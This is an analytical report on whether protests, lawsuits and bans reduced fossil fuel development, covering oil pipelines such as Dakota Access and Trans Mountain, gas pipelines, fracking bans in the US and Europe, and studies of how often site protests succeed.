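Dakota Access drew the largest protest. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected to the pipeline crossing the Missouri River just upstream of their reservation, and in 2016 thousands of people joined camps near the route. In December the Army refused permission for the crossing. By then Energy Transfer, the pipeline's developer, had built almost everything else. Trump ordered a quick approval in January 2017, and oil flowed by June. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the owners to shut the pipeline until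 the government had studied its effects properly, but an appeals court let it keep running. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace over the protests, and in 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million, which the judge later cut by about half.

Northern Gateway had a much weaker position. Canada's government approved it in 2014, but First Nations along the route went to court, and in June 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal canceled the approval because the government had not consulted them adequately. The ruling left Justin Trudeau's new government free to drop the project, which it did that November. The company, Enbridge, had not begun to build.

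The cancellation of Energy East is harder to attribute to protest. The pipeline had many opponents in Quebec, and in August 2017 the regulator decided to consider emissions from producing and burning the oil. TransCanada canceled the project two months later. But the price of oil was by then about half what it had been when the company proposed the pipeline, and Trump had revived Keystone XL in March, which gave TransCanada a shorter route to some of the same customers.

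Kinder Morgan owned the Trans Mountain pipeline, which already ran to the coast near Vancouver, and wanted to nearly triple its capacity. British Columbia's government opposed the expansion, and in 2018 police arrested more than 200 people who blocked the company's terminal. Kinder Morgan stopped most spending that April. The federal government then bought the pipeline for C$4.5 billion, so the project continued even though opposition appeared to have frightened off its investor. On the day Kinder Morgan's shareholders approved the sale, a court canceled the expansion's approval, again because of poor consultation and also because the review had ignored tanker traffic. The government redid the consultation and review and approved the project again. The expansion cost about C$34 billion, against a 2013 estimate of C$5.4 billion. Opposition caused some of the increase, as did floods, the pandemic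 and difficult terrain.

A private company would probably have abandoned it, but here taxpayers took on most of the risk.

Canada is now reconsidering failed pipeline proposals. In July 2026 Global News' *A look at defunct past pipeline pitches and their recent revivals* described new plans to send Alberta's oil west, east and south. In October Prime Minister Mark Carney backed a pipeline that would carry oil to tankers on the British Columbia coast, as Northern Gateway would have done (The Canadian Press' *Carney gives Alberta pipeline special interest designation, to be called Pacific Link* (2026)).

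### What happened to the oil sands

If these campaigns kept much oil in the ground, the effect should appear in Alberta's output, the price its producers received, or both. The discount in the table below is the price gap between the main American crude and Western Canadian Select, Alberta's standard heavy blend. Heavy oil sells for less because it costs more to refine, but the gap widens when producers compete for scarce pipeline space. All figures are approximate.

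| Year | Oil sands output, barrels a day | American crude price | Discount on Alberta's heavy oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.8 million | $94 | $21 |
| 2014 | 2.2 million | $93 | $19 |
| 2016 | 2.4 million | $43 | $14 |
| 2018 | 2.9 million | $65 | $26 |
| 2019 | 3.0 million | $57 | $13 |
| 2024 | 3.4 million | $76 | $15 |

Output never fell for long. It grew by more than half in the ten years after the State Department's report, despite a price collapse, a pandemic and the loss of three big pipelines. It grew partly because companies expanded lines that attracted less attention. In 2014 Enbridge wanted to send more oil through its Alberta Clipper pipeline, but the presidential permit for a larger flow was still pending. So it moved the oil across the border in a neighboring pipe that already had a permit, and switched it back on the other side. Environmental groups sued and lost. The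 expansion added about 350,000 barrels a day. In 2021 Enbridge replaced Line 3, which restored another 370,000, despite protests in Minnesota at which police made around 1,000 arrests.

Together with Trans Mountain, these projects added about 1.3 million barrels a day, a little over half of the roughly 2.5 million that Keystone XL, Northern Gateway and Energy East would have added. That share is only a rough estimate of how much of the canceled capacity was replaced. It could be too high because Enbridge and Kinder Morgan would probably have pursued their expansions anyway, or too low because oil companies are unlikely to have filled all the canceled lines.

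Rail filled part of the gap, though less smoothly than the State Department had expected. In late 2018 pipelines were full, railways wanted long contracts before they would add trains, and the discount stayed above $40 for weeks. Alberta's government ordered producers to cut output by 325,000 barrels a day from January 2019, then relaxed the order in stages and ended it in December 2020. It also leased 4,400 rail cars, which the next government gave up at a loss. Rail exports reached a record of about 412,000 barrels a day in February 2020, half of what Keystone XL would have carried, and then collapsed with the pandemic.

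The 2019 cut is the clearest case of a pipeline shortage holding back production. Even if the full cut had lasted a year, it would have withheld about 119 million barrels, slightly more than the world uses in a day. Producers can still sell most of that oil later.

Moving oil by rail is also dangerous. In July 2013 a runaway train loaded with North Dakota crude exploded in the center of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Pipeline opponents who mainly fear spills and fires may be worse off if the oil goes by rail instead.

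A pipeline shortage can also discourage projects that companies have not yet started, and these losses appear only as slower growth. There is direct evidence for a few. In September 2014, when oil still cost about $90 a barrel, the Norwegian company Statoil postponed a 40,000-barrel-a-day project and gave limited pipeline access as one reason, along with rising costs. Shell abandoned an 80,000-barrel-a-day project in October 2015 and cited the lack of infrastructure to reach world markets, although the oil price had halved by then. If pipelines were the whole reason for both decisions, Alberta lost 120,000 barrels a day of potential production. Multiplying that by the 0.6 from the formula, world consumption would have fallen by about 72,000 barrels a day, or less than 0.1%.

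The true loss may be several times larger. In 2014 Canada's oil producers' association forecast that the oil sands would produce 4.8 million barrels a day by 2030, and more recent forecasts are closer to 3.9 million. Cheaper oil accounts for much of that shortfall, since companies canceled projects all over the world after 2014. No available figure separates out the effect of pipelines. But the discount lowers the price of every barrel of heavy oil, including those that travel by pipeline. On 2.5 million barrels a day, an extra $5 discount costs producers about $4.6 billion a year, money they might otherwise have invested. The discount shrank by several dollars a barrel when the Trans Mountain expansion opened in 2024, which suggests that the pipeline shortage had been costing producers about that much per barrel.

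### Gas pipelines in the eastern United States

Natural gas is harder to reroute than oil because trains carry almost none of it. Blocking a gas pipeline should therefore hold back a larger share of the planned supply than blocking an oil pipeline, at least from the area where companies drill.

Much of America's gas comes from under Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio. Companies proposed the Atlantic Coast and Mountain Valley pipelines in 2014 to take it to the Southeast. Opponents fought both mostly in a federal appeals court in Virginia, which repeatedly threw out permits for crossing forests and streams or harming endangered species. Protesters also sat in trees on the Mountain Valley route for 932 days.

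Atlantic Coast's owners won a case in the Supreme Court in June 2020 but canceled the gas pipeline three weeks later. Its cost had risen from about $5 billion to $8 billion. Among other reasons, they cited a Montana ruling that had added to the project's risk by striking down a general federal permit for crossing streams. That ruling came in a lawsuit against Keystone XL, an oil pipeline 1,500 miles away in the West. The day after the cancellation, the Supreme Court restored the permit for every pipeline except Keystone XL.

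Mountain Valley's owners had more pipe in the ground and kept going. In June 2023 Congress approved all the remaining permits in a law raising the federal debt limit and barred courts from reviewing them. The pipeline opened a year later, more than five years late and at more than twice the original estimate of about $3.5 billion. The pipeline company Williams has proposed expanding an existing line through the Southeast by about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day, slightly more than Atlantic Coast would have carried.

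Gas output in Appalachia rose quickly until about 2021, then stayed near 35 billion cubic feet a day for several years, partly because there were too few pipelines and partly because prices were low. But drillers in Texas and Louisiana kept expanding, and American gas output kept setting records. The leakage formula also applies to gas, and s can be large within one well-connected country.

In the Northeast, state governments had more power to stop pipelines than protesters did. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can refuse to certify that an interstate pipeline meets its water quality standards. New York used this power in 2016 against the Constitution Pipeline, a 125-mile line from Pennsylvania, and Williams abandoned the project in 2020 after years of litigation. New York and New Jersey also rejected another Williams project, the Northeast Supply Enhancement, which would bring more gas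 to New York City.

When a pipeline isn't built, a region can burn oil or import liquefied gas instead, as New England did. Developers dropped plans for two large pipelines to the region in 2016 and 2017, partly because Massachusetts's highest court would not let electric utilities charge customers for one. During a cold spell that began in late December 2017, the region's power plants burned about two million barrels of oil in roughly two weeks. A month later a tanker delivered liquefied gas to Boston, some of it from Russia.

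In November 2025 New York approved one of the two Williams projects it had blocked, the Northeast Supply Enhancement, as energy bills rose and the Trump administration pressed for pipelines. New Jersey approved it the same month. Trump had let work resume on an offshore wind farm that New York wanted, and the White House said that Governor Kathy Hochul had accepted new pipelines in return. She denied making a deal. In June 2026 Trump accused her of going back on her word about the other project, Constitution, according to Marcellus Drilling News, a pro-drilling trade blog that sides with him.

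The Constitution pipeline is still in dispute. In August 2026, staff at the federal pipeline regulator issued a favorable environmental assessment, even though New York had demanded a full new study (*As FERC's Deadline for Public Comment on the Environmental Assessment*, 2026, by NYPIRG, a New York advocacy group that opposes the project). In October, campaigners finished a 108-mile walk to Albany to urge the state to stand firm (King, 2026, *The Trump administration wants to revive the Constitution Pipeline*). The same month, the Energy Department offered up to $42 million of defense funding for permits and preparation. Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) notes that the department did not explain why a company with record results needed the money.

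The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) argues that the Constitution pipeline would lower heating and electricity costs across the Northeast. Catskill Mountainkeeper, a local environmental group, replies in *After BAAJA, NY Electeds Must Stop Trump's Constitution Pipeline Giveaway* (2026) that no utility has signed up for the gas, and suspects that the real customers would be AI data centers. When New York refused the permit in 2016, gas producers had reserved all of the pipeline's capacity. If no buyers appear this time, the pipeline could fail even without New York's opposition.

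## Did bans on fracking reduce drilling or move it?

Companies frack a well by pumping water, sand and chemicals into it at high pressure. Since the early 2000s they have combined this with wells that turn sideways and run for a mile or more through a layer of shale, a dense rock that otherwise yields little oil or gas.

If a state bans fracking, most of the shale gas beneath it stays in the ground for as long as the ban lasts. But companies can invest in drilling other formations instead, and the United States has many. A ban can therefore stop fracking where it applies and make almost no difference to the country's gas output.

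### The towns that passed bans

Local bans spread widely in New York, where towns control their own zoning. Dokshin (2017), in *Fuel for Debate*, found that 164 of the state's 994 towns and cities passed a ban or moratorium between March 2010 and July 2013. Companies had applied to drill 92 large fracked wells, nearly all close to the Pennsylvania border. Only three of the 65 communities within 10 miles of a proposed well passed one (4.6%, compared with 16.5% statewide). Bans were most likely about 40 miles from the nearest proposed well.

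Dokshin's explanation is that people across much of upstate New York worried about polluted water and heavy trucks, but only landowners above the best shale could expect lease payments and royalties. Many of these landowners formed coalitions to bargain with gas companies. Towns in counties with such a coalition were about half as likely to pass a ban as similar towns elsewhere. Dokshin did not measure how many residents had signed leases, so this is indirect evidence that leaseholders defeated the bans. In one heavily leased town that he studied closely, 95 residents spoke at hearings on a proposed ban, and 21 of them opposed the ban. The typical supporter of fracking owned about 87 acres, and the typical opponent of fracking owned fewer than three.

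Campaigns for a ban appeared in 245 communities. Communities close to a proposed well were as likely to have a campaign as similar communities 40 miles away, but the campaigns nearest the proposed wells usually lost.

Party politics mattered more as fracking became a national issue. In early 2010, towns with more Democratic voters were no more likely than others to pass a ban. By mid-2013, a town whose Democratic vote was 12 percentage points above average was more than twice as likely to pass one as an average town. Nine of the communities with bans were not above either of the two shale formations that companies wanted to drill.

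Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, studied how local campaigns began. They followed 3,322 communities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013 and recorded every screening of *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary in which people living near gas wells set fire to their tap water. Anti-fracking events were about 45% more frequent than otherwise expected in the two months after a nearby screening, and about 19% more frequent over four months. Places with more events were more likely to pass a ban.

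Activists may have chosen to show the film where people were already angry, so Vasi and colleagues compared towns that had screenings with similar towns that did not. They still found an effect over two months. The comparison can't account for differences that nobody measured, so the true effect may be smaller.

They also found fewer protest events in places with many active wells nearby, whereas Dokshin found that campaigns were just as common near proposed wells. Timing may explain the difference. New York's wells had only been proposed, but many people living near Pennsylvania's wells were already earning royalties or had signed agreements not to discuss their dealings with gas companies.

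The New York bans stopped no large fracked wells in those years, because a state moratorium already blocked them. Many of the bans also covered land that no company wanted to drill. Vasi and colleagues count more than 240 local bans across the four states, yet gas output from the Marcellus Shale, the main formation there, grew nearly 13-fold between January 2007 and March 2015.

### New York and Pennsylvania

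The Marcellus Shale runs under both New York and Pennsylvania, so the rock is similar on each side of the border, but the two states' policies are very different. In 2008 New York's legislature made it easier to get permits for shale wells. The governor signed the law but ordered an environmental review first. Observers expected the review to take about a year, but opponents pressed the state into several further rounds, and it took six years.

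New York announced a permanent ban in December 2014. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the state health department had reviewed the evidence on air and water pollution in a 184-page report, and the acting health commissioner called it "reckless to proceed" without more research. Local bans probably contributed to the decision too. That June, the state's highest court had confirmed that towns could ban drilling through zoning. State officials then calculated that town bans and their own planned restrictions would put about 63% of the state's Marcellus acreage off limits, which weakened the economic case for allowing fracking on the rest.

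Companies drilled 332 shale wells in Pennsylvania in 2008 and 1,352 in 2012 (Cosgrove, LaFave and colleagues, 2015, *The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development*). The state's shale gas output rose from a few billion cubic feet a month in 2009 to more than 250 billion in 2013. At Pennsylvania's 2012 pace, drilling New York's 92 proposed wells would have taken less than a month, although companies would surely have applied to drill many more there without the moratorium.

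Opponents of fracking in New York therefore kept gas in the ground, but little of Pennsylvania's boom can have come from drilling displaced from New York. Companies had leased land on both sides of the border and would have drilled the Pennsylvania side anyway. Some rigs and crews did become available for Pennsylvania, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *No Fracking In New York?* (2014) reports that both industry and environmental groups thought the ban could be good for the state.

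The ban was also only one of the reasons New York's shale went undrilled. The average price of natural gas in the United States fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2012, largely because shale wells were producing so much gas. By the time the ban came, some companies had let their New York leases expire. Much of the state's shale was also thinner or shallower than the best rock in Pennsylvania.

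If southern New York would have produced a billion cubic feet of gas a day without the ban, the lost output was around 1% of the American total, or about a twentieth of what Pennsylvania produces now. By the leakage formula from the pipeline section, other producers would have replaced much of it. The ban did not reduce gas use in New York, which is one of the largest gas-consuming states and gets most of its supply from Pennsylvania.

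Researchers disagree about whether the ban made New Yorkers poorer. Cosgrove and colleagues compared counties on either side of the New York–Pennsylvania border from 2001 to 2013. They found that fracking raised employment and wages in Pennsylvania's mining and construction industries but reduced manufacturing employment, with no significant effect on total employment or wages. A 2025 study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, compared seven counties in each state from 2002 to 2022 and concluded that the ban had reduced jobs and income in New York, according to the Daily Signal. The two studies cover different years and counties, and the Heritage study also measures economic output per person, which can rise without much benefit to local workers when royalties and profits go elsewhere.

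### Bans in places with working wells

Denton, Texas, is a college town above the Barnett Shale, where companies first made shale gas profitable. Hart Energy reports that Denton had about 270 wells when it voted on a fracking ban in November 2014. Nearly 59% of voters supported the ban, although Dokshin's results suggest that a town with this much drilling would reject one. Much of the gas under Denton belonged to people who lived elsewhere, so many residents had the noise and fumes without the royalties.

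The state's oil and gas association and land office sued within hours, Courthouse News reports. The Texas legislature then passed House Bill 40, which gave the state control of oil and gas and left cities with limited powers over matters such as noise and traffic. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in May 2015. According to The Texas Tribune, one Denton councilman called the law "draconian" but thought the city would probably lose in court. The council repealed the ban in June, and drillers went back to work.

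Denton's vote left opponents of fracking worse off, both there and in other Texas cities. Many cities had set their own minimum distances between wells and homes, but in 2015 House Bill 40 cast doubt on any rule that the industry could call unreasonable. Oklahoma passed a similar law the same year. States can also override local rules on where companies may build data centers.

Courts and legislatures have mostly overturned local bans in states where drilling was already a big business. Ohio's supreme court ruled against local drilling rules in 2015, and Colorado's struck down Longmont's ban and Fort Collins's moratorium in 2016. Bans have lasted mainly in places with little or nothing to drill. In 2012, Vermont became the first state to ban fracking, but it has no shale gas, and Dokshin calls the ban entirely symbolic.

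After the 2016 ruling, opponents in Colorado put Proposition 112 on the statewide ballot. It would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and water sources, when the existing minimum for homes was 500 feet. The state regulator estimated that this would rule out drilling on about 85% of Colorado's state and private land, though horizontal wells drilled from elsewhere could have reached some of the oil and gas beneath it. The industry spent about $40 million against the measure, many times what its supporters spent, and about 55% of voters rejected it in November 2018.

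Democrats won full control of the state government in the same election. In April 2019 they passed a law that required the regulator to put public health and safety ahead of encouraging production, and gave local governments a say over where wells go. In 2020 the regulator adopted a 2,000-foot minimum distance between wells and homes, with exceptions.

Two years after losing the vote, opponents thus got four-fifths of the distance they had asked for. This was largely because party control had changed, although the campaign had helped make wells near homes a major issue. The new rules seem to have reduced output modestly. Colorado produced roughly a tenth less oil in 2024 than in 2019, but the 2020 price crash accounts for some of that. Most drilling takes place in Weld County, whose government supports it.

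### The European bans

In 2011 the US government estimated that France and Poland each had about as much recoverable shale gas as any country in Europe, enough to supply them for decades. Protesters and governments in the two countries responded very differently to the prospect of drilling.

| Country | What the government did | Shale wells that companies fracked |
|---|---|---|
| France | Banned fracking in July 2011 | None |
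| Bulgaria | Banned fracking in January 2012 | None |
| Germany | Banned it in shale from 2017, except for up to four test wells | One |
| Britain | Halted it in England in November 2019 | Three |
| Poland | Encouraged it | About 25 |

The French government quietly granted exploration permits in the south in 2010, and in February 2011 thousands of people protested in the village of Villeneuve-de-Berg. Parliament banned fracking that July, before anyone had drilled. Politicians on the left and right supported a ban, with a presidential election less than a year away. France also got most of its electricity from nuclear power, so it needed gas less than its neighbors did.

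Bulgaria moved even faster. The government gave the American company Chevron an exploration permit in 2011. People protested in several cities in January 2012, and within days the government withdrew the right to frack and parliament voted for a ban. Bulgaria gave up the chance to produce its own gas while it was buying almost all its supply from Russia.

Germany's law bans fracking in shale but allows it, under tighter rules, in the sandstone where German companies had used it since the 1960s. Opponents therefore stopped a new form of fracking without ending the existing one.

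#### Britain up to 2026

In 2011 the company Cuadrilla fracked Britain's first shale well, near Blackpool, and caused small earthquakes. The government halted fracking for more than a year, then required companies to pause whenever a tremor reached magnitude 0.5, which is too weak for people to feel. Lancashire's county council refused permission for Cuadrilla's next wells in 2015, but the national government overruled it in 2016. Protests at the site continued for years.

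Cuadrilla finally fracked there in 2018. The earthquake limit stopped work so often that the company fully fracked only two of the 41 planned sections of its first well. In August 2019, fracking at the second well caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9, which people felt across the area. The government announced a moratorium that November, six weeks before a general election. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it about a month later.

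The earthquakes were the ministers' reason for ending fracking, but protest also contributed. Opponents delayed the project by several years, and fracking had become unpopular enough that ending it was an easy choice before an election. Public distrust probably also influenced the strict limit on tremors.

The moratorium was still in force in late 2026, but it is not written into law, according to Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent*. Reform UK, a right-wing party, wants to develop shale gas. On November 4, Andy Burnham's Labour government introduced a bill that aims to block fracking permanently (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). The bill had not become law by November 24, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to pass an Energy Independence Act?* (2026).

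The bill would end new licenses to explore for oil and gas, but it would not stop every kind of fracking. Hayhurst (2026) explains in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* that the English moratorium covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Companies want to inject smaller amounts at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, argues that these smaller operations crack rock only close to the well and don't carry the same risks. Opponents in Parliament, including the Labour member for one of the areas, call the threshold a loophole.

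Drill or Drop (2025), a news site that covers onshore drilling in Britain, reports that companies have given up all but 10 of the 88 onshore licenses the government offered in its most recent round. The moratorium would discourage companies from keeping a license for shale, but doubts about the geology would too.

### Protest or poor geology?

Poland is the best evidence of what might have happened without the bans. Its government badly wanted shale gas, partly to depend less on Russia, and opposition was mostly limited to a few villages. In 2012 Polish geologists cut the estimate of recoverable gas from about 5,300 billion cubic meters to between 346 and 768 billion. Extracting all of that over 30 years would have yielded 12 to 26 billion cubic meters a year. Companies drilled about 70 exploration wells, but the ones they fracked produced too little gas to cover their costs. ExxonMobil left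 in 2012, and Chevron and ConocoPhillips followed in 2015. Poland has never produced shale gas commercially.

Companies were also disappointed in Sweden and Denmark. In Britain, a 2019 study of rock samples put the gas in the main shale formation at about a tenth of an earlier official estimate, though Cuadrilla disputed the study's finding.

European shale companies also lacked the local allies that American ones had. In the United States a landowner often owns the gas underground and can lease it, but in most of Europe the state owns it, so a farmer near a well puts up with the truck traffic and receives no royalties. This would have made local support harder to win, even where the rock was excellent. Europe had far fewer drilling rigs than the United States, and more people lived near the places where companies wanted to drill.

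Even if the geology in France and Bulgaria was poor, protest clearly stopped exploration there. Companies had been willing to spend money to find out whether the rock was better than Poland's, but the bans came before they could. Judging by Poland, the two countries probably gave up a fairly small chance of a large industry. Crediting French protesters with keeping the whole official estimate in the ground would therefore be far too generous.

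### Gas from America

Europe ended up using shale gas from the United States, where most gas comes from shale. American companies began exporting liquefied gas from the Gulf Coast in 2016, and the first cargo for Europe reached Portugal that April. Exports to Europe rose sharply after Russia cut its pipeline deliveries in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 the European Union bought about 45 billion cubic meters of American liquefied gas, roughly a sixth of its gas imports, and it bought much more in 2025.

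France banned fracking at home but found it hard to avoid importing fracked gas. In 2020 the energy company Engie, in which the French state holds a large stake, dropped talks on buying gas from a planned Texas export terminal after the government raised concerns about emissions from fracking. In 2022, as Russian supplies shrank, Engie signed a 15-year contract with the same developer.

American gas mainly replaced supplies from Russia and aging European gas fields, not gas that the bans had kept in the ground. If Europe had developed its own shale, it might have needed fewer American cargoes, but Poland's results suggest the difference would have been small. The bans spared people in France and Bulgaria from living near wells, but to the extent that imports replaced local gas, people in Texas and Louisiana lived near wells instead. The exchange may even have been a loss for climate campaigners,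 because liquefying gas and shipping it across the Atlantic adds emissions.

### American output kept rising

The bans and restrictions came during one of the fastest expansions in the history of the gas industry. The output figures are approximate.

| Year | US shale gas output, trillion cubic feet | Restrictions that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | New York ordered its review |
| 2011 | 8 | France banned fracking |
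| 2014 | 13 | New York announced its ban and Denton voted for one |
| 2019 | 26 | Colorado tightened its rules and England stopped fracking |
| 2022 | 28 | England lifted its moratorium and restored it |

US oil output from shale and similar rock grew from well under a million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 8 million in 2023. National output could have grown slightly faster without the bans, but the difference would be too small to see in these figures. The states that produce most of the oil and gas never banned fracking, and Texas overruled the city of Denton's ban.

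Falling prices have reduced drilling more than bans have. American shale gas output appears to have dipped in 2024, the first annual fall since the boom began, because a mild winter left so much unsold gas that prices fell and companies drilled less.

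## How often does site protest succeed, and when?

Wyhl, Keystone XL and Denton became famous because they were unusual, so judging how often protest stops a project takes a much larger set of cases, including little-known ones. The largest collection is the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database that researchers in Barcelona and their partners started in 2011. Academics, activists and journalists submit conflicts over mines, dams, power plants and other projects, and the Barcelona team checks each entry against published sources.

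### What the large studies found

*Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2,743 conflicts from the atlas. Mining accounted for 21% of them and fossil fuels for 17%. In 11% of the conflicts, the project was cancelled.

Temper and colleagues (2020), in *Movements shaping climate futures*, studied only energy conflicts. They started with 2,909 conflicts in the atlas, dropped the older ones and those unrelated to energy, and kept 649, according to *Protestas contra proyectos energéticos “marrones” y “verdes”* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same study. Of these, 371 concerned fossil fuels and 278 concerned low-carbon projects, including 160 dams and 22 nuclear sites. More than a quarter of the 649 projects were canceled, suspended or delayed.

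*How social movements contribute to staying within the global carbon budget* (Thiri, Villamayor-Tomás and colleagues, 2022) uses academic literature instead of the atlas. It draws on 45 English-language articles and book chapters describing 57 campaigns against fossil fuel projects in 29 countries.

| Study | Cases | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheidel and colleagues | 2,743 environmental conflicts | Canceled | 11% |
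| Temper and colleagues | 649 energy conflicts | Canceled, suspended or delayed | More than 25% |
| Thiri and colleagues | 57 fossil fuel campaigns | Stopped for good | 28% |
| Thiri and colleagues | The same 57 campaigns | Postponed by at least a month | 46% |

The first two studies draw on the same database, so they don't independently confirm each other. Much of the gap between their results probably comes from what they count, since a suspended or delayed project may still open. Outcomes can also change after a study records them. Thiri and colleagues recorded Keystone XL as postponed because the studies they reviewed came out before President Biden revoked its permit. Half of the conflicts that Scheidel and colleagues analyzed began in 2008 or later, so some of those projects may have been canceled since.

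The rate in the third study is high probably because scholars wrote about campaigns that achieved something. Thiri and colleagues acknowledge that published case studies include extreme examples, both victories and defeats, so their percentages describe the literature rather than protest in general.

None of these rates measures the effect on an industry. Thiri and colleagues warn that canceling a coal plant in one place can lead a company to open one elsewhere, and only 6 of their 57 cases included any estimate of the emissions avoided. One of those estimates is from Germany, where a coalition of climate groups is said to have prevented 18 of 30 planned coal facilities and 94.7 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. The figure is right only if the companies would have built all 18 and no other fossil fuel plant ran more to replace them. The European Union also caps total emissions from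 power plants and factories, so other companies could have used some of the permits that the 18 would have needed.

### Conflicts are a poor sample of projects

Scheidel and colleagues call the atlas a convenience sample, meaning a collection of the cases that contributors happened to know about and could document. A project that nobody opposed can't appear in it at all. To estimate how many projects protest stops, a researcher also needs to know how many projects face opposition, and how many of those would have failed anyway:

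share of all projects that protest stops = share opposed × (c − f)

Here c is the cancellation rate among opposed projects, and f is the rate at which the same projects would have failed without protest.

There is a good estimate of the share of wind projects that face opposition. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau, Lovering and co-authors, 2023) started from a list of wind projects from 2000 to 2016 instead of a list of conflicts, and found significant opposition to 17% of the projects in the United States and 18% in Canada. If 11% of the opposed US projects were stopped, as in the atlas, and none of the opposed projects would have failed without protest, protest would have stopped 1.9% of all US projects. If 10% of the opposed projects would have failed anyway, protest would have stopped less than 0.2%. Wind farms are not typical of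 the atlas, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how far the success rate among conflicts can be from the success rate among all projects.

The hardest part is finding the value of f. The 75% withdrawal rate among American grid applications is far higher than the 11% in the atlas, but this doesn't mean that protest protects projects, because the two rates describe projects at different stages. Many applications for a grid connection are speculative, whereas many conflicts in the atlas concern mines and dams that companies had already built. Neither rate can serve as a baseline for the other.

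#### Starting with the communities

*Putting Social Movements in their Place* avoids part of this problem because its sample of 20 communities did not depend on whether anyone had protested. McAdam and Boudet argue that scholars exaggerate how common and important movements are, partly because they tend to study successful struggles.

McAdam's count of a single movement among the 20 depends on how a movement is defined. Rachel Wright and Boudet, in *To Act or Not to Act* (2012), examined 20 communities from the same research project and counted movements in 10, evidently by a looser standard. They found that the objective danger of a proposed facility did little to explain who mobilized. People were less inclined to object if their town was struggling economically or already had a similar industry.

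McAdam and Boudet (2012), in the book's chapter *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects*, looked for combinations of conditions that preceded opposition, much as Giugni and Yamasaki did for policy change. The book also compares what happened to projects with and without opposition. Sovacool, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Conflicted transitions*, read the book's results as evidence that companies were less likely to build where people mobilized. This is better evidence than a success rate from the atlas because the sample includes communities without opposition. But the sample is small, and the communities that mobilized were unusual in other ways too.

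#### Sites chosen to avoid a fight

Low levels of protest may result from how planners choose sites. In *Site Fights* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich studied where governments put nuclear plants, dams and airports, using close to 500 Japanese municipalities and cases from France and the United States. He concluded that planners look for places where civic groups are weak because they expect less trouble there. When people resist anyway, agencies often begin with coercion, such as expropriating land or sending in the police. They turn to financial incentives and publicity campaigns only when opponents keep up the pressure.

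Planners also want cheap land with few neighbors, and such places tend to have fewer organizations, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is deliberate. If Aldrich is right, though, the data are misleading in two ways. Places with strong groups may never receive a proposal, so their influence doesn't appear in lists of conflicts or cancellations. And the places that do receive proposals are the least able to fight them, which would make protest look rarer and weaker than it could be.

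This kind of influence also tends to displace projects rather than prevent them, so the industry loses nothing except perhaps a better site.

### What successful campaigns have in common

#### Acting early

In the atlas, 17% of campaigns that began before construction ended in cancellation, about twice the rate for those that began during construction or after the damage was done. Scheidel and colleagues suggest this is because, before construction, sunk costs are lower and officials still have decisions to make.

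Part of the difference probably has nothing to do with protest. Projects at the planning stage also fail more often for lack of money, customers or permits, so a campaign that starts early is more likely to be under way when a project collapses for one of these reasons. The same doubt applies to the many towns that restricted data centers before a developer had applied.

#### Combining methods

Projects were canceled in 16% of cases where opponents used ten or more forms of protest, compared with 7% where they used fewer than five. Lawsuits alone made no significant difference, but the cancellation rate was 15.5% when opponents both sued and formally objected to the environmental review. The rate was 26.7% when they did both, started early and used at least ten forms of protest.

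That last figure rests on 101 conflicts, 27 of which ended in cancellation. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%. Scheidel and colleagues also compared strategies without adjusting for the type of project, the country or the size of the movement. A large, well-funded group can pay for lawyers and organize many kinds of protest, and it might have won with fewer tactics. Famous conflicts also attract more detailed reporting, so the atlas probably lists more of the tactics used in them.

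Thiri and colleagues found a similar pattern, but their numbers are small enough to inspect directly.

| Tactic | Outcome | Campaigns that used it | Campaigns that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tactics together | Project stopped for good | 16 of 45 | 0 of 12 |
| Lawsuits | Project postponed | 9 of 12 | 17 of 45 |
| Civil disobedience | Project postponed | 17 of 29 | 9 of 28 |
| Lobbying or coalitions | Project postponed | 5 of 21 | 21 of 36 |
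| Lobbying or coalitions | New rules or laws | 13 of 21 | 11 of 36 |

All 16 campaigns that stopped a project combined several tactics, but most of the other campaigns did too, so this is weak evidence that combining tactics works. Thiri and colleagues also tested six tactics against around ten outcomes, so about three links would look significant by chance.

In the last two rows, campaigns that lobbied officials were less likely to hold up a project but about twice as likely to win new rules. Since a rule applies to every later project, lobbying might affect an industry more than blockades do, even if it holds up fewer projects. But campaigners are more likely to lobby when officials are already willing to listen, which could also explain why those campaigns won more rules.

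Sovacool and colleagues tried to repeat this kind of analysis with 130 conflicts from 2010 to 2020 in seven regions that depend heavily on fossil fuels or other energy industries, including Silesia in Poland, central Appalachia and the Norwegian coast. They originally wanted to find out which tactics were associated with a decision to build or not to build, but they found no strong link across the whole sample. Their detailed knowledge of some cases convinced them that a successful lawsuit could matter, but they concluded that showing this would take a different kind of study, such as one limited to a single type of facility in a single country. Their result is a good reason not to treat the 26.7% as a formula for winning.

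#### Allies in office

Sovacool and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found fairly consistent evidence that support from government officials helps opponents. Broad coalitions also seem to help, while the evidence on protest and litigation is mixed. The evidence on officials fits Kolb's finding that party conflict mattered more than the strength of the antinuclear movement. It also fits the history of Keystone XL, which opponents needed two sympathetic presidents to stop.

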